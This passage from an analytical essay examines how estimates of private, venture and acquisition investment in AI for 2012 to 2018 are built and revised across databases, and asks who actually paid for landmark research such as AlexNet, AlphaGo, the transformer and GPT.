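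Acquisitions probably account for most of the rest. Our World in Data reports that the undisclosed portion of CSET's data is typically around 40 percent. If that applied to the 1,412 American deals of 2019, about 565 lacked an amount, and CSET's method gave them an average of almost $40 million each. That average is plausible for a mix of many small funding rounds and some sales of whole companies, but it is far too high for typical AI venture deals, whose median was $5 million even in 2025, after years of growth. After estimating the undisclosed acquisitions, CSET found that acquisitions outside China may have exceeded venture capital from 2015 to 2019. The increase is much smaller in China, where acquisitions played a smaller part.

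The $47.5 billion estimate is probably too high. The OECD argues that large deals are more likely to have public amounts, and the same argument applies to acquisitions. If it holds, acquisitions with known prices tend to be larger than those without, so their median overstates the missing prices. The disclosed $25.2 billion is a minimum for the deals CSET found, and the actual total is probably between the two figures, perhaps nearer the lower one.

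Imputation can also raise or lower the apparent rate of growth. France's total grew 245 percent from 2015 to 2019 without imputed values but 94 percent with them, because CSET's estimates added proportionally more to the 2015 total than to the 2019 one. Small markets are the most affected, since a few acquisitions with estimated prices can outweigh all disclosed investment.

### Revising the series as late reports arrive

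The most recent figures in any series are the least complete. The OECD cautioned in 2019 that its numbers for the first half of 2018 were likely to be too low because new deals take time to reach Crunchbase, and that the delay may differ between countries. PitchBook, which also sells deal data, revised earlier quarters in its *Q1 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator* (2025) to reflect newer information. The Emerging Technology Observatory marks recent years as incomplete in its files.

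A series can therefore show a slowdown in its last year that later disappears. By November 2019 the AI Index had recorded $37.4 billion of private investment for the year so far, or about $44 billion a year at that pace. The 2026 edition puts private investment in 2019 at $58.2 billion.

Totals for early years can change even more. The OECD's figure for 2012 almost tripled, from under $3 billion in the 2021 summary, *A sharp increase in AI-related venture capitalist investments could transform global economies*, to about $8.3 billion in the 2026 edition, although both figures came from Preqin.

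The OECD explains that Preqin often adds deals retroactively, particularly smaller ones, but that can't easily account for the whole change. The average AI venture deal in 2014, the earliest year for which the OECD gives an average, was $11.2 million. At that size, it would take more than 470 additional deals to make up the missing $5.3 billion, and many more if the deals were small. The OECD had found fewer than 200 AI deals in its Crunchbase data for all of 2011.

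A wider definition of AI probably explains much of the difference between editions. The current methods note, *Preqin data*, lists keywords for generative AI and for computing hardware, including "semiconductor", "data centre" and "integrated circuit". If matching one of these keywords is enough to classify a company as AI, then the 2026 edition counts chip start-ups that people in 2012 would not have called AI companies. The OECD also warns that the concepts its algorithm recognises as AI-related may change between versions.

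Some revisions are smaller. The 2021 summary put 2019 investment in AI companies in health care, drugs and biotechnology at $6 billion, and the 2026 edition puts it at about $8 billion. But the Quid figures changed at least as much as the OECD's for 2012. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) put investment of all four types at $67.9 billion in 2020. The 2026 edition puts it at $221.9 billion, and its figure for private investment alone, $73.8 billion, is larger than the old total.

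Growth rates are reliable only when both figures come from the same edition. Comparing the OECD's 2012 figure from the 2021 edition with its 2025 figure from the 2026 edition gives growth of at least 86-fold, but using the 2026 edition for both years gives 31-fold.

The totals also differ in how they treat inflation. The OECD's series is in each year's dollars, while Our World in Data converts CSET's figures to 2021 dollars with the US consumer price index. It chose that index because none covers the particular things that AI companies buy. Neither series shows how much research the money could pay for, because the price of some important AI technology has fallen quickly, and a given sum probably bought more computing in 2018 than in 2012.

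### Three totals for 2018

The gap between the AI Index's $40.4 billion and Stanford HAI's $79.6 billion comes mostly from the types of deals each counts. Stanford HAI's chart shows $43.1 billion of private investment and $21.9 billion of acquisitions for 2018. The rest must be minority stakes and public offerings.

| Step | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Private investment, AI Index, 2019 edition | 40.4 |
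| Change in private investment between the editions | +2.7 |
| Acquisitions | +21.9 |
| Minority stakes and public offerings | +14.6 |
| Corporate investment, Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | 79.6 |

The two figures for private investment differ by only 7 percent, which is reassuring, but larger changes may have offset each other. For instance, late reports would have raised the total, while the higher funding threshold would have lowered it slightly.

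A second figure in the 2019 edition fits the main series less well. The AI Index found that 4,403 companies had received $55.7 billion in the year to July 2019, but its main series has only $77.8 billion for the 22 months from January 2018 to early November 2019, or about $42 billion a year. The main text calls the $55.7 billion private investment, but the appendix describes a search for companies that had received private investment, gone public or been acquired, so the sum may include some acquisitions and public offerings. The search also had no $400,000 threshold, which would add many companies but little money.

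That edition of the AI Index also gives average growth of "over 48%" for 2010 to 2018. The figure most likely covers only the years since 2014, because Mehra reported average growth of 48 percent a year for that period in her presentation.

CB Insights' total of $22.1 billion for 2018 is much harder to reconcile with the others. It covers the funding of AI start-ups, so it should be close to the AI Index's $40.4 billion. The country figures show that the two sources disagree mainly about companies outside the United States. For the year to July 2019, the AI Index counted $19.8 billion for American companies, not far above CB Insights' $13.3 billion for 2018 and $17 billion for 2019. For Chinese companies it counted $16.6 billion, against CB Insights' $4.7 billion and $2.9 billion. Its total for the rest of the world was also several times larger.

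The two sources roughly agree about the United States but disagree about nearly everywhere else. CB Insights may have missed foreign deals, or it may not have counted some very large Chinese companies as AI companies. A few companies could account for most of the difference, as Toutiao did in the OECD's data for 2017. Nobody can tell which explanation is right without both lists of companies.

The Stanford HAI and CSET totals still disagree when they cover roughly the same kinds of deal. For 2019, Stanford HAI's figures for private investment and acquisitions add up to $94.6 billion. CSET found nearly $40 billion of disclosed investment and thought the true total could be twice that. CSET compiled its figure soon after the end of the year, while Quid has had until 2025 to add to its own, so deals reported late probably explain part of the gap. The rest must come from which companies were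 counted, but the documents give only the rules for choosing companies, not the lists that resulted.

For 2018, $40 billion to $43 billion is a reasonable estimate of private investment in AI companies as Quid defines them, and about $80 billion is reasonable for all four deal types. A stricter definition of an AI company could justify a figure close to CB Insights' $22 billion.

### Why AI's share can rise without more AI investment

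Reporting AI's share of all venture capital avoids some of these problems. If a database misses a tenth of AI investment and a tenth of other investment, the share stays the same. But the share can rise either because AI investment grows or because other investment shrinks.

The years after 2021 are an extreme case of AI's share of venture capital rising while the amount invested in AI barely changed. In the OECD data, AI companies received $257.3 billion of venture capital in 2021 and $258.7 billion in 2025, an increase of half a percent. Venture capital outside AI fell by about 69 percent, from more than $540 billion to $168 billion, which brought the total down from over $800 billion to $427.1 billion. That fall explains almost all of the rise in AI's share, from about 32 percent to 61 percent.

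The measured share also varies by database. MUFG, citing PitchBook data, reports that AI received 53 percent of worldwide venture capital in 2025, eight percentage points below the OECD's figure.

Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, analyse this problem for many kinds of ratio. One of their examples comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two AI models. Between June and August 2024, the share of comparisons that involved Anthropic's Claude models fell from 34.6 to 16.4 percent because new models had taken up more than half of the comparisons. With the mix of Claude models held constant, the models' win rate against the same opponents hardly changed.

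The paper is mainly about an OECD index of AI hiring relative to all hiring, but its argument also applies to investment. Measured in logarithms, the growth of AI's share of venture capital is the growth of AI investment minus the growth of all venture capital. If a researcher looks for a link between that share and some measure of research progress, a fall in total venture capital enters the calculation exactly as a rise in AI investment would. The result mixes any effect of AI funding with the effects of whatever happened to other start-ups, and Bertamini and colleagues prove that this mixture can be positive or negative even when the true effect of AI funding is zero.

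They ask publishers to release the two underlying amounts along with the ratio. The OECD already does this for venture capital, which makes it possible to separate A from B. Even with both amounts, something else, such as a change in interest rates, may still affect both AI funding and the outcome the researcher is studying.

AI's rising share of venture funding is easier to trust for 2012 to 2018. US venture funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2017, so AI's share rose because its funding grew faster than the market, not because money left other fields.

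## Public offerings and acquisitions

Acquisitions, minority stakes and public offerings made up 46 percent of the $79.6 billion that Stanford HAI counts as corporate investment in AI in 2018. In the AI Index's 2019 data, such deals were 8 percent of all deals but about half of the money, so the average one was more than eleven times as large as the average private investment. A single deal can therefore change a year's total. Much of the money also goes to shareholders rather than the company.

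### How many AI companies were sold

*Acquiring AI Companies* (Corrigan, Luong and Schoeberl, 2024) uses PitchBook data to count purchases of whole companies in which the buyer or the target was American. The number of AI companies bought grew more than fivefold, from 34 in 2014 to 179 in 2018. A broader count of AI-related acquisitions rose only from 247 to 409 over the same period. In most of the early deals in that broader count, an AI company bought a company that had nothing to do with AI, as Uber later did when it bought the delivery firm Postmates.

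CB Insights (2019) counted 166 acquisitions of AI companies worldwide in 2018, up 38 percent from 2017 and more than six times the number in 2013. This total is smaller than Corrigan and colleagues' count for the United States alone, probably because CB Insights leaves out purchases made through subsidiaries and defines AI companies differently. Growth was similar in both sources, with the American count rising 40 percent in 2018. The Star's *Acquisitions accelerate as tech giants seek to build AI smarts* (2017) had already reported 34 acquisitions in the first quarter of 2017, more than twice as many as a year before.

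The increase in acquisitions was only partly due to there being more AI companies to buy. The number of AI companies founded each year in the United States grew by 75 percent between 2014 and 2017, according to Corrigan and colleagues, while the number bought almost quadrupled.

CB Insights counted 635 acquisitions of AI companies between 2010 and August 2019. Apple made 20 of them, Google 14 and Microsoft 10, together only 7 percent of the total. About two-thirds of the acquisitions were by companies that bought just one AI company. Many of those buyers were retailers, insurers or health care companies, which presumably wanted a working product. McDonald's, for example, paid $300 million for Dynamic Yield, whose software personalises what customers see.

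Large technology firms often bought companies for their researchers. Vanian (2018), in *The 9 Companies Behind the A.I. Acquisition Boom*, described them as buying start-ups for top talent and new data science. CB Insights also pointed to an acute shortage of AI specialists. It found 66 acquisitions of companies working on speech, language or computer vision, about a tenth of all acquisitions, and wrote that large technology companies used such purchases to strengthen their AI research and development. Other purchases may also have brought in good researchers, but the number of companies sold mostly measures demand for AI products.

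### What the buyers paid

The amounts paid for AI companies rose less steadily than the number of companies sold. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) breaks its totals down by type of deal, and the 2026 edition gives the same figures for 2017 and 2018. The last column below is the total minus acquisitions and private investment.

| Year | AI companies bought, US buyer or target | Acquisitions worldwide ($ billion) | Private investment ($ billion) | Minority stakes and public offerings ($ billion) |
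|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 71 | 13.1 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
| 2017 | 128 | 24.7 | 25.7 | 3.3 |
| 2018 | 179 | 21.9 | 43.1 | 14.6 |

In 2018 the number of companies bought rose by 40 percent while the amount paid fell by 11 percent. Acquisitions account for more than half of the growth in corporate investment in 2017, when investment sped up in every series. Private investment also grew by 50 percent that year, so the jump was not due to acquisitions alone.

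The figures for these deals change much more between editions of the AI Index than those for private investment. In the 2021 edition, the total value of all deals other than private investment fell from $20.8 billion in 2017 to $7.5 billion in 2018. In the current edition, it rose from $28 billion to $36.5 billion. Anyone using the older edition would have concluded that the market for AI companies collapsed in 2018. Stanford HAI explains that Quid keeps widening the set of companies it tracks, which raises the totals for past years. Adding one company that had sold for several billion dollars could reverse the trend.

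This instability also makes it hard to test CSET's suggestion, made with only moderate confidence, that acquisitions outside China may have exceeded venture capital. In Stanford HAI's figures for 2016 to 2018, acquisitions came to $59.6 billion, or 69 percent of private investment. Those figures include China, where acquisitions mattered less, and private investment is a wider category than venture capital, so the ratio of acquisitions to venture capital outside China would be higher.

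By contrast, a McKinsey Global Institute estimate cited by the OECD put acquisitions at about 10 percent of all AI investment in 2016 and investment in start-ups at about 20 percent. That is $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion in acquisitions, less than a third of Stanford HAI's figure for the same year. CSET's claim could still be right, but it depends on CSET's estimates for undisclosed deals, which are probably too high.

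### How Alibaba changed 2014

Alibaba's public offering in September 2014 may be the largest "AI investment" of the period, though Stanford HAI no longer counts it. The Chinese online retailer sold shares in New York at $68 each, initially raising $21.8 billion. The banks running the offering then used an option to sell another 48 million shares, which brought the total to about $25.03 billion, according to RTTNews' *Alibaba Reports Approx. $25.03 Bln In Gross Proceeds From IPO* (2014). It was the largest public offering in the world at the time.

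The AI Index's 2019 edition included this sum and noted that it explained the jump in public offerings in 2014. The 2026 edition puts all four types of deal at $19.04 billion that year, $6 billion less than Alibaba's offering alone, so its total can't include the whole offering. If it included only the roughly $10 billion that Alibaba itself received, all other AI investment would have had to fall by more than a third from 2013. Most likely, Quid no longer classifies Alibaba as an AI company.

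Alibaba's $25 billion public offering in 2014 could reasonably be counted or left out, since the company used machine learning widely but made its money from online shopping. The choice has a large effect on the investment trend, even though the AI research is the same either way. The current series leaves the offering out and shows investment growing by a third in 2015 and 4.2-fold from 2014 to 2018. Including it would raise the 2014 total to about $44 billion. Investment would then appear to triple in 2014, fall by 42 percent in 2015, and grow only 1.8-fold from 2014 to 2018.

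Alibaba received about $10.1 billion, or 40 percent, of the $25 billion raised in its public offering. Lorenzetti (2014), in *China's Alibaba launches record public stock offering*, reported that the company would keep nearly $8.3 billion of the first $21.8 billion. Yahoo, an early investor, sold about a quarter of its stake for more than $8 billion, and Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma stood to make about $900 million. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba IPO* adds that Alibaba sold 26.1 million of the extra shares for another $1.8 billion.

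The bankers' fees provide a check on this share. The South China Morning Post, citing a regulatory filing, reported that Alibaba would pay $121.8 million in commissions and the selling shareholders would pay $178.6 million. If both paid the same rate, Alibaba sold 41 percent of the shares by value.

### Mobileye, from offering to sale

Mobileye, an Israeli firm that makes camera systems and chips to help drivers avoid collisions, is much more clearly an AI company than Alibaba. It went public in New York seven weeks before Alibaba did. Mobileye (2014) announced that investors had bought 40.9 million shares at $25 each, for a total of $1.023 billion. Only 8.3 million of those were new shares sold by the company.

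| Where the money went | $ million |
|---|---|
| Existing shareholders, before their costs | 815 |
| Mobileye, after expenses | 194 |
| Mobileye's expenses | 14 |
| Total paid by investors | 1,023 |

Mobileye therefore kept 19 percent of the money. It planned to spend it on general corporate purposes and an inventory of its EyeQ chips. Some of this may have paid for research, but the announcement listed no specific amount for it.

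Mobileye's shareholders before the offering included venture capital funds, Goldman Sachs, the car rental company Enterprise Holdings and an Israeli provident fund, according to Globes' *Mobileye IPO creates many millionaires*. The shareholders who sold received $815 million, which would appear in records of AI investment only if they put it into another AI company.

Mobileye was worth $5.31 billion at the offering price. Its shares rose 48 percent on the first day of trading, which took its value to $7.86 billion, according to Globes' *Mobileye IPO haul over $1b; share price soars*, but the company received none of that increase.

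In 2017 Intel bought Mobileye for considerably more than the $7.86 billion it was worth on its first day of trading. Intel paid the shareholders, many of whom had bought their shares on the stock exchange and had never given Mobileye any money. The deal could account for most of that year's $11.6 billion rise in Stanford HAI's figure for acquisitions, since even a price of $7.86 billion would be two-thirds of the increase.

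The published totals don't list individual deals from 2017, so it isn't certain that Quid counted Intel's purchase of Mobileye. Our World in Data describes the Quid series as covering privately held companies, and Mobileye was publicly traded when Intel bought it. However, the largest AI acquisitions that Stanford HAI lists for 2022 include Nuance and Citrix, which were both publicly traded when their buyers agreed to purchase them. The five largest deals on that list total $56.9 billion, about two-thirds of all the money in AI acquisitions that year. Citrix accounts for $17.2 billion, although the list describes its business as data management and human resources technology and doesn't mention AI.

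### Why an acquisition price is not research funding

If Quid counted both of Mobileye's deals, its total includes what investors paid for shares in the company in 2014 and what Intel paid for shares in it in 2017. Intel's payment bought everything that earlier investors had funded, including the research, products and customers. Each figure is correct, but their sum doesn't measure spending on building the company.

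Adding a company's sale price to the funds it raised overstates investment, and the error grows with the company's success. According to Corrigan and colleagues, DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, had raised just over $26 million by spring 2012, and Google bought it for $650 million in 2014. The sale price makes up nearly all of the combined figure.

The OECD avoids most of this double counting by excluding mergers and secondary stock purchases from its venture capital series, under rules set out in *Preqin data*. This suits research on how much young companies could spend, but a researcher studying how much buyers thought AI companies were worth would want to include acquisitions.

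Even the price of an acquisition can be uncertain. When General Motors bought the driverless-car company Cruise in 2016, the press reported a price well above the purchase price that General Motors later gave in its filings. A reported price can include shares and bonuses that founders and engineers receive only if they stay for several years. Accountants treat those payments as wages for future work, so the purchase price excludes them, even though engineers' pay for future work is the part of the deal closest to research spending.

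Cruise also raised money after the sale, including SoftBank's 2018 investment, which the OECD counts as start-up funding. A broad total could therefore include Cruise's early funding, its sale and its later funding. Only the money from the sale went mainly to former owners.

### What a sale can do for research

Money that goes to shareholders can still help research indirectly. A venture capital fund can repay its investors only if someone eventually buys the shares it holds, so few funds would invest in early rounds if they expected no buyers for AI companies later. A large sale also gives founders and investors money for new companies and may persuade others that AI is worth funding. On this argument, the prospect of payouts like the $815 million that Mobileye's shareholders received was part of what had drawn investors in years earlier.

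The hope of a sale can lead investors to put more into start-ups, but that extra money already appears in the totals as seed and venture rounds, so sale prices should not be added to research funding. Measuring how strongly investors and inventors respond to such rewards would require causal studies.

A sale can also move researchers to an owner with more money and computers. Google's purchase of DNNresearch in 2013 is probably the clearest example. Geoffrey Hinton, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever set up the company after their program won the 2012 ImageNet contest. It had no product and no other employees, so Google was in effect buying their time and knowledge. All three joined Google, though Hinton kept a part-time post at the University of Toronto. In 2014 Sutskever and two Google colleagues published an influential method for translating sentences with neural networks.

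Google did not disclose what it paid for DNNresearch, so a series that leaves out undisclosed amounts would count the sale as zero. The 2019 AI Index counted Alibaba's public offering as $25 billion, although few people would say the offering did more for AI research than the DNNresearch sale.

The contribution of the purchase itself is harder to judge. The three did their prize-winning work at a university before the company existed, so they can't have done it in order to sell the company. Google might also have hired them without buying anything. If the move did speed up their later work, the main reasons were probably Google's computers, data and colleagues. The purchase only gave the researchers access to these resources, which Google paid for from its own budget.

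Acquisitions can also slow research. A large company may buy a young competitor to stop it from becoming a threat, and then have less reason to invest in new technology. Corrigan and colleagues found that Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta bought AI companies an average of 4.8 years after founding, compared with 7.4 years for other buyers. This is consistent with the four companies removing rivals early, but they may instead have been better at spotting promising technology. The data don't cover the buyers' motives, and Corrigan and colleagues don't claim to settle the question.

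Companies can now get much of what Google got from DNNresearch without an acquisition. In July 2025 Google hired key staff from Windsurf, a start-up that makes AI tools for programmers, and agreed to pay $2.4 billion to license some of its technology, according to Stanford HAI. A licence fee doesn't fit any of the four types of deal in Quid's definitions, so a total based on those definitions would exclude the $2.4 billion.

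## Who paid for the research of the period

Large technology companies paid for much of the best-known AI research of 2012 to 2018 out of their own revenue. Universities, governments and donors paid for most of the rest. Deal databases record almost none of this money, although venture capital paid for at least one important result and helped start the laboratory that produced it.

### An estimate of internal spending

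The McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, estimated that worldwide investment in AI in 2016 was $26 billion to $39 billion. According to the OECD, about 70 percent of this was internal corporate spending, 20 percent was investment in start-ups and 10 percent was acquisitions. That works out at roughly $18 billion to $27 billion spent internally and $5 billion to $8 billion invested in start-ups. Large technology companies accounted for three-quarters of the total.

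Few companies publish what they spend on AI, so McKinsey estimated it. It looked at 35 large technology and advanced manufacturing companies that were investing in AI, worked out AI spending as a share of revenue for some of them, and applied that share to all 35. If the share were 2 percent, for instance, a company with $50 billion of revenue would count as spending $1 billion.

This method's estimate could be too high or too low. The companies with usable figures were probably the ones most committed to AI, so their ratio may be too high for the others. The estimate also covers the cost of both developing and deploying AI products, and most deployment isn't research as the *Frascati Manual* defines it. But it leaves out every company beyond the 35.

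The 70 percent share also depends on McKinsey's low figures for outside investment. The AI Index's current figures for 2016 are $17.1 billion of private investment and $13.1 billion of acquisitions. Combining those with McKinsey's estimate of internal spending lowers the internal share to between 38 and 47 percent. This is a little unfair, because Quid has kept adding companies to its records while nobody has extended McKinsey's list of 35. Still, it is safer to say that internal spending was about as large as outside investment, and perhaps much larger, than to quote 70 percent.

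### Ten landmark results

Both kinds of spending mix research with product work, so their relative size doesn't show who paid for new methods. Looking at who employed or funded the people behind well-known results is more direct.

| Year | Result | What it did | Where the authors worked | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | Won the ImageNet contest | University of Toronto | University and Canadian public funds |
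| 2013 | word2vec | Turned words into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning | Google | Google's revenue |
| 2013 | Deep Q-network | Learned to play Atari video games from the screen image | DeepMind, before its sale | Venture capital and wealthy individuals |
| 2014 | Generative adversarial networks | Produced images by training two networks against each other | Université de Montréal | Mostly Canadian public funds |
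| 2014 | Attention | Let a translation network focus on the relevant words | Jacobs University Bremen and Université de Montréal | Mostly Canadian public funds |
| 2015 | ResNet | Made much deeper networks trainable | Microsoft | Microsoft's revenue |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | Beat a champion at the board game Go | DeepMind, after its sale | Alphabet's revenue |
| 2017 | Transformer | Replaced older language network designs with one built on attention | Google, with a Toronto student working there | Google's revenue |
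| 2018 | GPT | Learned from unlabelled text, then adapted to specific language tasks | OpenAI | Donations |
| 2018 | BERT | Learned from text by filling in missing words | Google | Google's revenue |

Five of the ten results came from companies spending their own revenue, and four of those five came from Google or its parent, Alphabet. Three came from universities and one from a charity. Only the Atari program was funded with money that a deal database would record.

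The sources of money sometimes overlapped. Ian Goodfellow, who led the work on generative adversarial networks, held a Google fellowship as a student in Montreal. Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for video games, so buyers of gaming hardware had in effect paid to develop the chips.

The list has only ten examples, so choosing different ones could change the outcome. Someone who worked on speech or robotics would choose differently, and Google's results may be better known partly because Google is famous.

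### A count of notable models

The research group Epoch AI keeps a much longer list of "notable" models, chosen by criteria such as record performance, historical importance or frequent citation. Stanford HAI lists the twenty organisations with the largest number of notable models between 2014 and 2025. The grouping by funding source below is new.

| Type of organisation | Organisations and their models | Total | Share |
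|---|---|---|---|
| Companies listed on a stock exchange | Google 191, Meta 86, Microsoft 42, Nvidia 29, Alibaba 25, Baidu 13, Salesforce 12 | 398 | 60% |
| Universities | Stanford 26, Tsinghua 26, Carnegie Mellon 25, Berkeley 20, Washington 19, Oxford 17, MIT 15, New York University 11, Chinese University of Hong Kong 10 | 169 | 26% |
| Unlisted companies with outside investors | OpenAI 59, Anthropic 13, ByteDance 10 | 82 | 12% |
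| Non-profit institute | Allen Institute for AI 12 | 12 | 2% |

Google's total includes DeepMind, and a model by several organisations can count once for each of them.

The 12 percent for unlisted companies is probably too high for the period before 2019. Only about 200 of the roughly 800 notable models in Stanford HAI's yearly counts since 2014 appeared by the end of 2018. Anthropic was founded in 2021, and OpenAI, which published 19 of its 59 models in 2025, relied on donations until 2019. The cut-off at twenty organisations biases the figure the other way, because it would exclude a start-up that produced one or two notable models and then ran out of money or was bought.

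According to the AI Index's 2023 edition, universities produced most notable models until 2014, and industry has produced most of them since. In 2025, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models and universities produced one on their own.

The role of outside investors has changed just as much. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which all raised very large sums from investors, produced 31 of the 95 notable models of 2025. The weak connection between funding totals and major research was therefore specific to 2012 to 2018, when Google could pay for most of the leading work from advertising and the best-funded start-ups were not yet research laboratories.

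### DeepMind under investors and under Google

DeepMind did important research under both kinds of funding, so its history is useful for comparing them. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the company in London in 2010, and the venture capitalist Peter Thiel invested that year. City AM's *Google snaps up London start up in £400m deal* lists Thiel's firm Founders Fund, a trust led by Elon Musk, and Skype developer Jaan Tallinn as small shareholders. In a comment on the forum post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn wrote that his fund had joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent.

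By the time of its sale to Google, DeepMind had at least 50 staff and, according to Silicon UK, had raised more than $50 million. This was generous funding for the time, given that the company had almost nothing to sell, and it paid for research. In December 2013 DeepMind published the Atari program, which learned several games with the same method and beat a skilled human player at some of them. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* is therefore wrong to suggest that DeepMind had done nothing of note when Google bought it a month later.

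DeepMind was running short of investors' money. *Book review*, a LessWrong post summarising Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of the company, recounts that Thiel declined to invest further in late 2012 because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis disliked spending so much time on fundraising. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis mainly wanted enough computing power for the research, and Google could credibly promise it.

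Google confirmed in January 2014 that it had bought DeepMind, but did not confirm the price. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) cites reports of $400 million to $500 million. City AM gave the price as £400 million, about $650 million at the exchange rate of the time, which matches the price in The Spectator. Hassabis received $136 million, probably more than twice what investors had put into the company in total. *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* at Companies House, the British company register, shows that within days DeepMind had reported that all three founders were no longer directors.

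#### What the laboratory cost

DeepMind remained a separate British company and had to keep publishing accounts, which give a rare view of what a corporate AI laboratory costs.

| Year | Revenue (£ million) | Staff costs (£ million) | Profit or loss (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | 105 | −127 (before tax) |
| 2017 | 54 | 200 | −302 |
| 2018 | 103 | 398 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | | −477 |
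| 2022 | 1,081 | | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | | 174 |

Some sources, such as Business Insider, give DeepMind's 2017 loss as £281.9 million, which is the figure before tax. The £302 million figure comes from Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*, which also gives the 2018 figures. The 2016 staff costs include related items such as travel and office equipment.

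Alphabet paid more than DeepMind's losses alone suggest. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* reports that DeepMind's entire revenue in 2016 came from work for other parts of Alphabet. If that remained true through 2018, Alphabet covered nearly all of DeepMind's costs from 2016 to 2018, about £1.1 billion. That is more than twenty times the venture capital that press reports mention. Staff made up about 70 percent of the cost in 2018. Computing may have cost more than the accounts suggest, since it isn't clear how fully Google charged DeepMind for using its data centres.

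Alphabet provided much of the money as loans, which do not appear in deal databases. City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts* reported that DeepMind owed £1.04 billion at the end of 2018, of which £883 million was due to Alphabet. In 2019 Google waived £1.1 billion of loans and interest, according to the finance magazine CFO, so the loans were closer to a research grant.

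DeepMind's later profits don't mean that its research had begun to pay for itself, because Alphabet can turn a loss into a profit by paying its subsidiary more. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) shows revenue of £1,527 million in 2023, all of it paid by other companies in the group for research and development. In the following year's edition, revenue fell by £202 million while profit rose by £61 million. Neither the later profits nor the losses of 2016 to 2018 show whether the research was any good, but the losses do show who was paying for it.

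With venture capital, DeepMind grew into a company that Google wanted to buy, and Google's revenue then paid for AlphaGo. *Book review* cites OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that DeepMind could have raised enough money to get that far as an independent company, though it would have been hard. But both raised their largest sums years later, when investors had far more evidence that large models worked, so we can infer little from them about what Hassabis could have raised in 2014.

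### OpenAI as a charity

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory with $1 billion in pledges from Musk, Thiel, Sam Altman and other donors. It has since said that it received about $130 million in donations in total. Like grants, donations don't count towards investment totals.

As a US charity, OpenAI had to publish its tax filings. In 2016 it spent about $11 million, including more than $7 million on pay and benefits. Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the AlexNet paper with two others, had left Google to lead OpenAI's research and received about $1.9 million. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, around a quarter of its expenses for the year. According to Business Insider, DeepMind's expenses that year were £333.8 million, more than ten times OpenAI's total.

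OpenAI published GPT in June 2018, while it was still funded by donations. It could do this on a small budget partly because Google had already paid to develop the transformer, on which GPT was based, and had published it for anyone to use. The transformer in turn drew on earlier work on attention that was supported by Canadian public funds. A list of who paid for each result therefore leaves out part of the cost, because it omits the funding for the earlier research.

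In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, explaining that it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The result came before the investment, which then paid for much larger models. OpenAI's history gives considerable support to the idea that private investment was necessary for progress in language models, but only from 2019 onward.

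### What became of the driverless-car money

Outside investment does not seem to produce technical progress reliably. By mid-2018, driverless cars had taken a larger share of AI start-up funding than any other use, yet two of the best-funded companies no longer exist as independent developers of driverless taxis.

In February 2017, Ford promised $1 billion over five years to Argo AI, which was a few months old. Volkswagen later invested as well. The two carmakers stopped funding Argo in October 2022, and it closed. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Some of the research survives, including Argoverse, a driving dataset that Argo released in 2019 and that university researchers still use.

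Cruise's funding shows how far a database entry can differ from the money a company receives. The OECD attributes $3.35 billion of it to SoftBank, but General Motors announced that $2.25 billion would come from SoftBank's Vision Fund and $1.1 billion from General Motors itself. SoftBank would pay $900 million at the start and the other $1.35 billion once Cruise's cars were ready for commercial service.

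SoftBank never made the second payment, of $1.35 billion. In 2022 General Motors bought SoftBank's shares for $2.1 billion and invested the $1.35 billion itself. Cruise therefore received just over a quarter of the $3.35 billion from SoftBank. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024, about a year after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco and California suspended the company's permits. By then it had spent more than $10 billion on the project. It moved some of Cruise's engineers to driver-assistance systems for ordinary cars.

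Waymo, the most successful robotaxi company in the United States, raised no outside money between 2012 and 2018. Google started it as an internal project in 2009 and had spent about $1.1 billion on it by the end of 2015, according to testimony in Waymo's later lawsuit against Uber. Outside investors first joined in March 2020, in a $2.25 billion round that included Alphabet. By 2025, Waymo's cars were giving hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several American cities.

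These cases don't show that internal funding works better than outside funding. Apple paid for its own car project for about ten years and cancelled it in 2024 without selling a car. Waymo also started seven years before Argo, and much of the "outside" money for Argo and Cruise came from carmakers' own revenue. The OECD's current series still includes corporate venture capital, which is investment by established companies in start-ups.

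The driverless-car figures show that a field's share of investment is a poor guide to which of its companies will make the most technical progress. A ranking of the companies by outside funding in 2018 would have put Cruise near the top and left out Waymo.

### What start-ups contributed indirectly

A defender of the funding totals could reply that landmark papers and model counts leave out most of what start-ups do for research. Start-ups also train people, make tools and chips, and push larger companies to spend more.

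The argument that venture investors helped research by bringing people together is convincing in some cases. DeepMind's investors paid for about three years of hiring and joint work before Google bought the company, and many of the people who built AlphaGo were already there. Salesforce is a smaller example. The research group behind its 12 notable models grew out of MetaMind, a venture-backed start-up that it bought in 2016. In both cases a modest amount of venture capital brought a team together, and a larger company then paid for most of the team's results. But most of these researchers had trained at universities, so public money had usually helped to develop the skills that the start-ups brought together.

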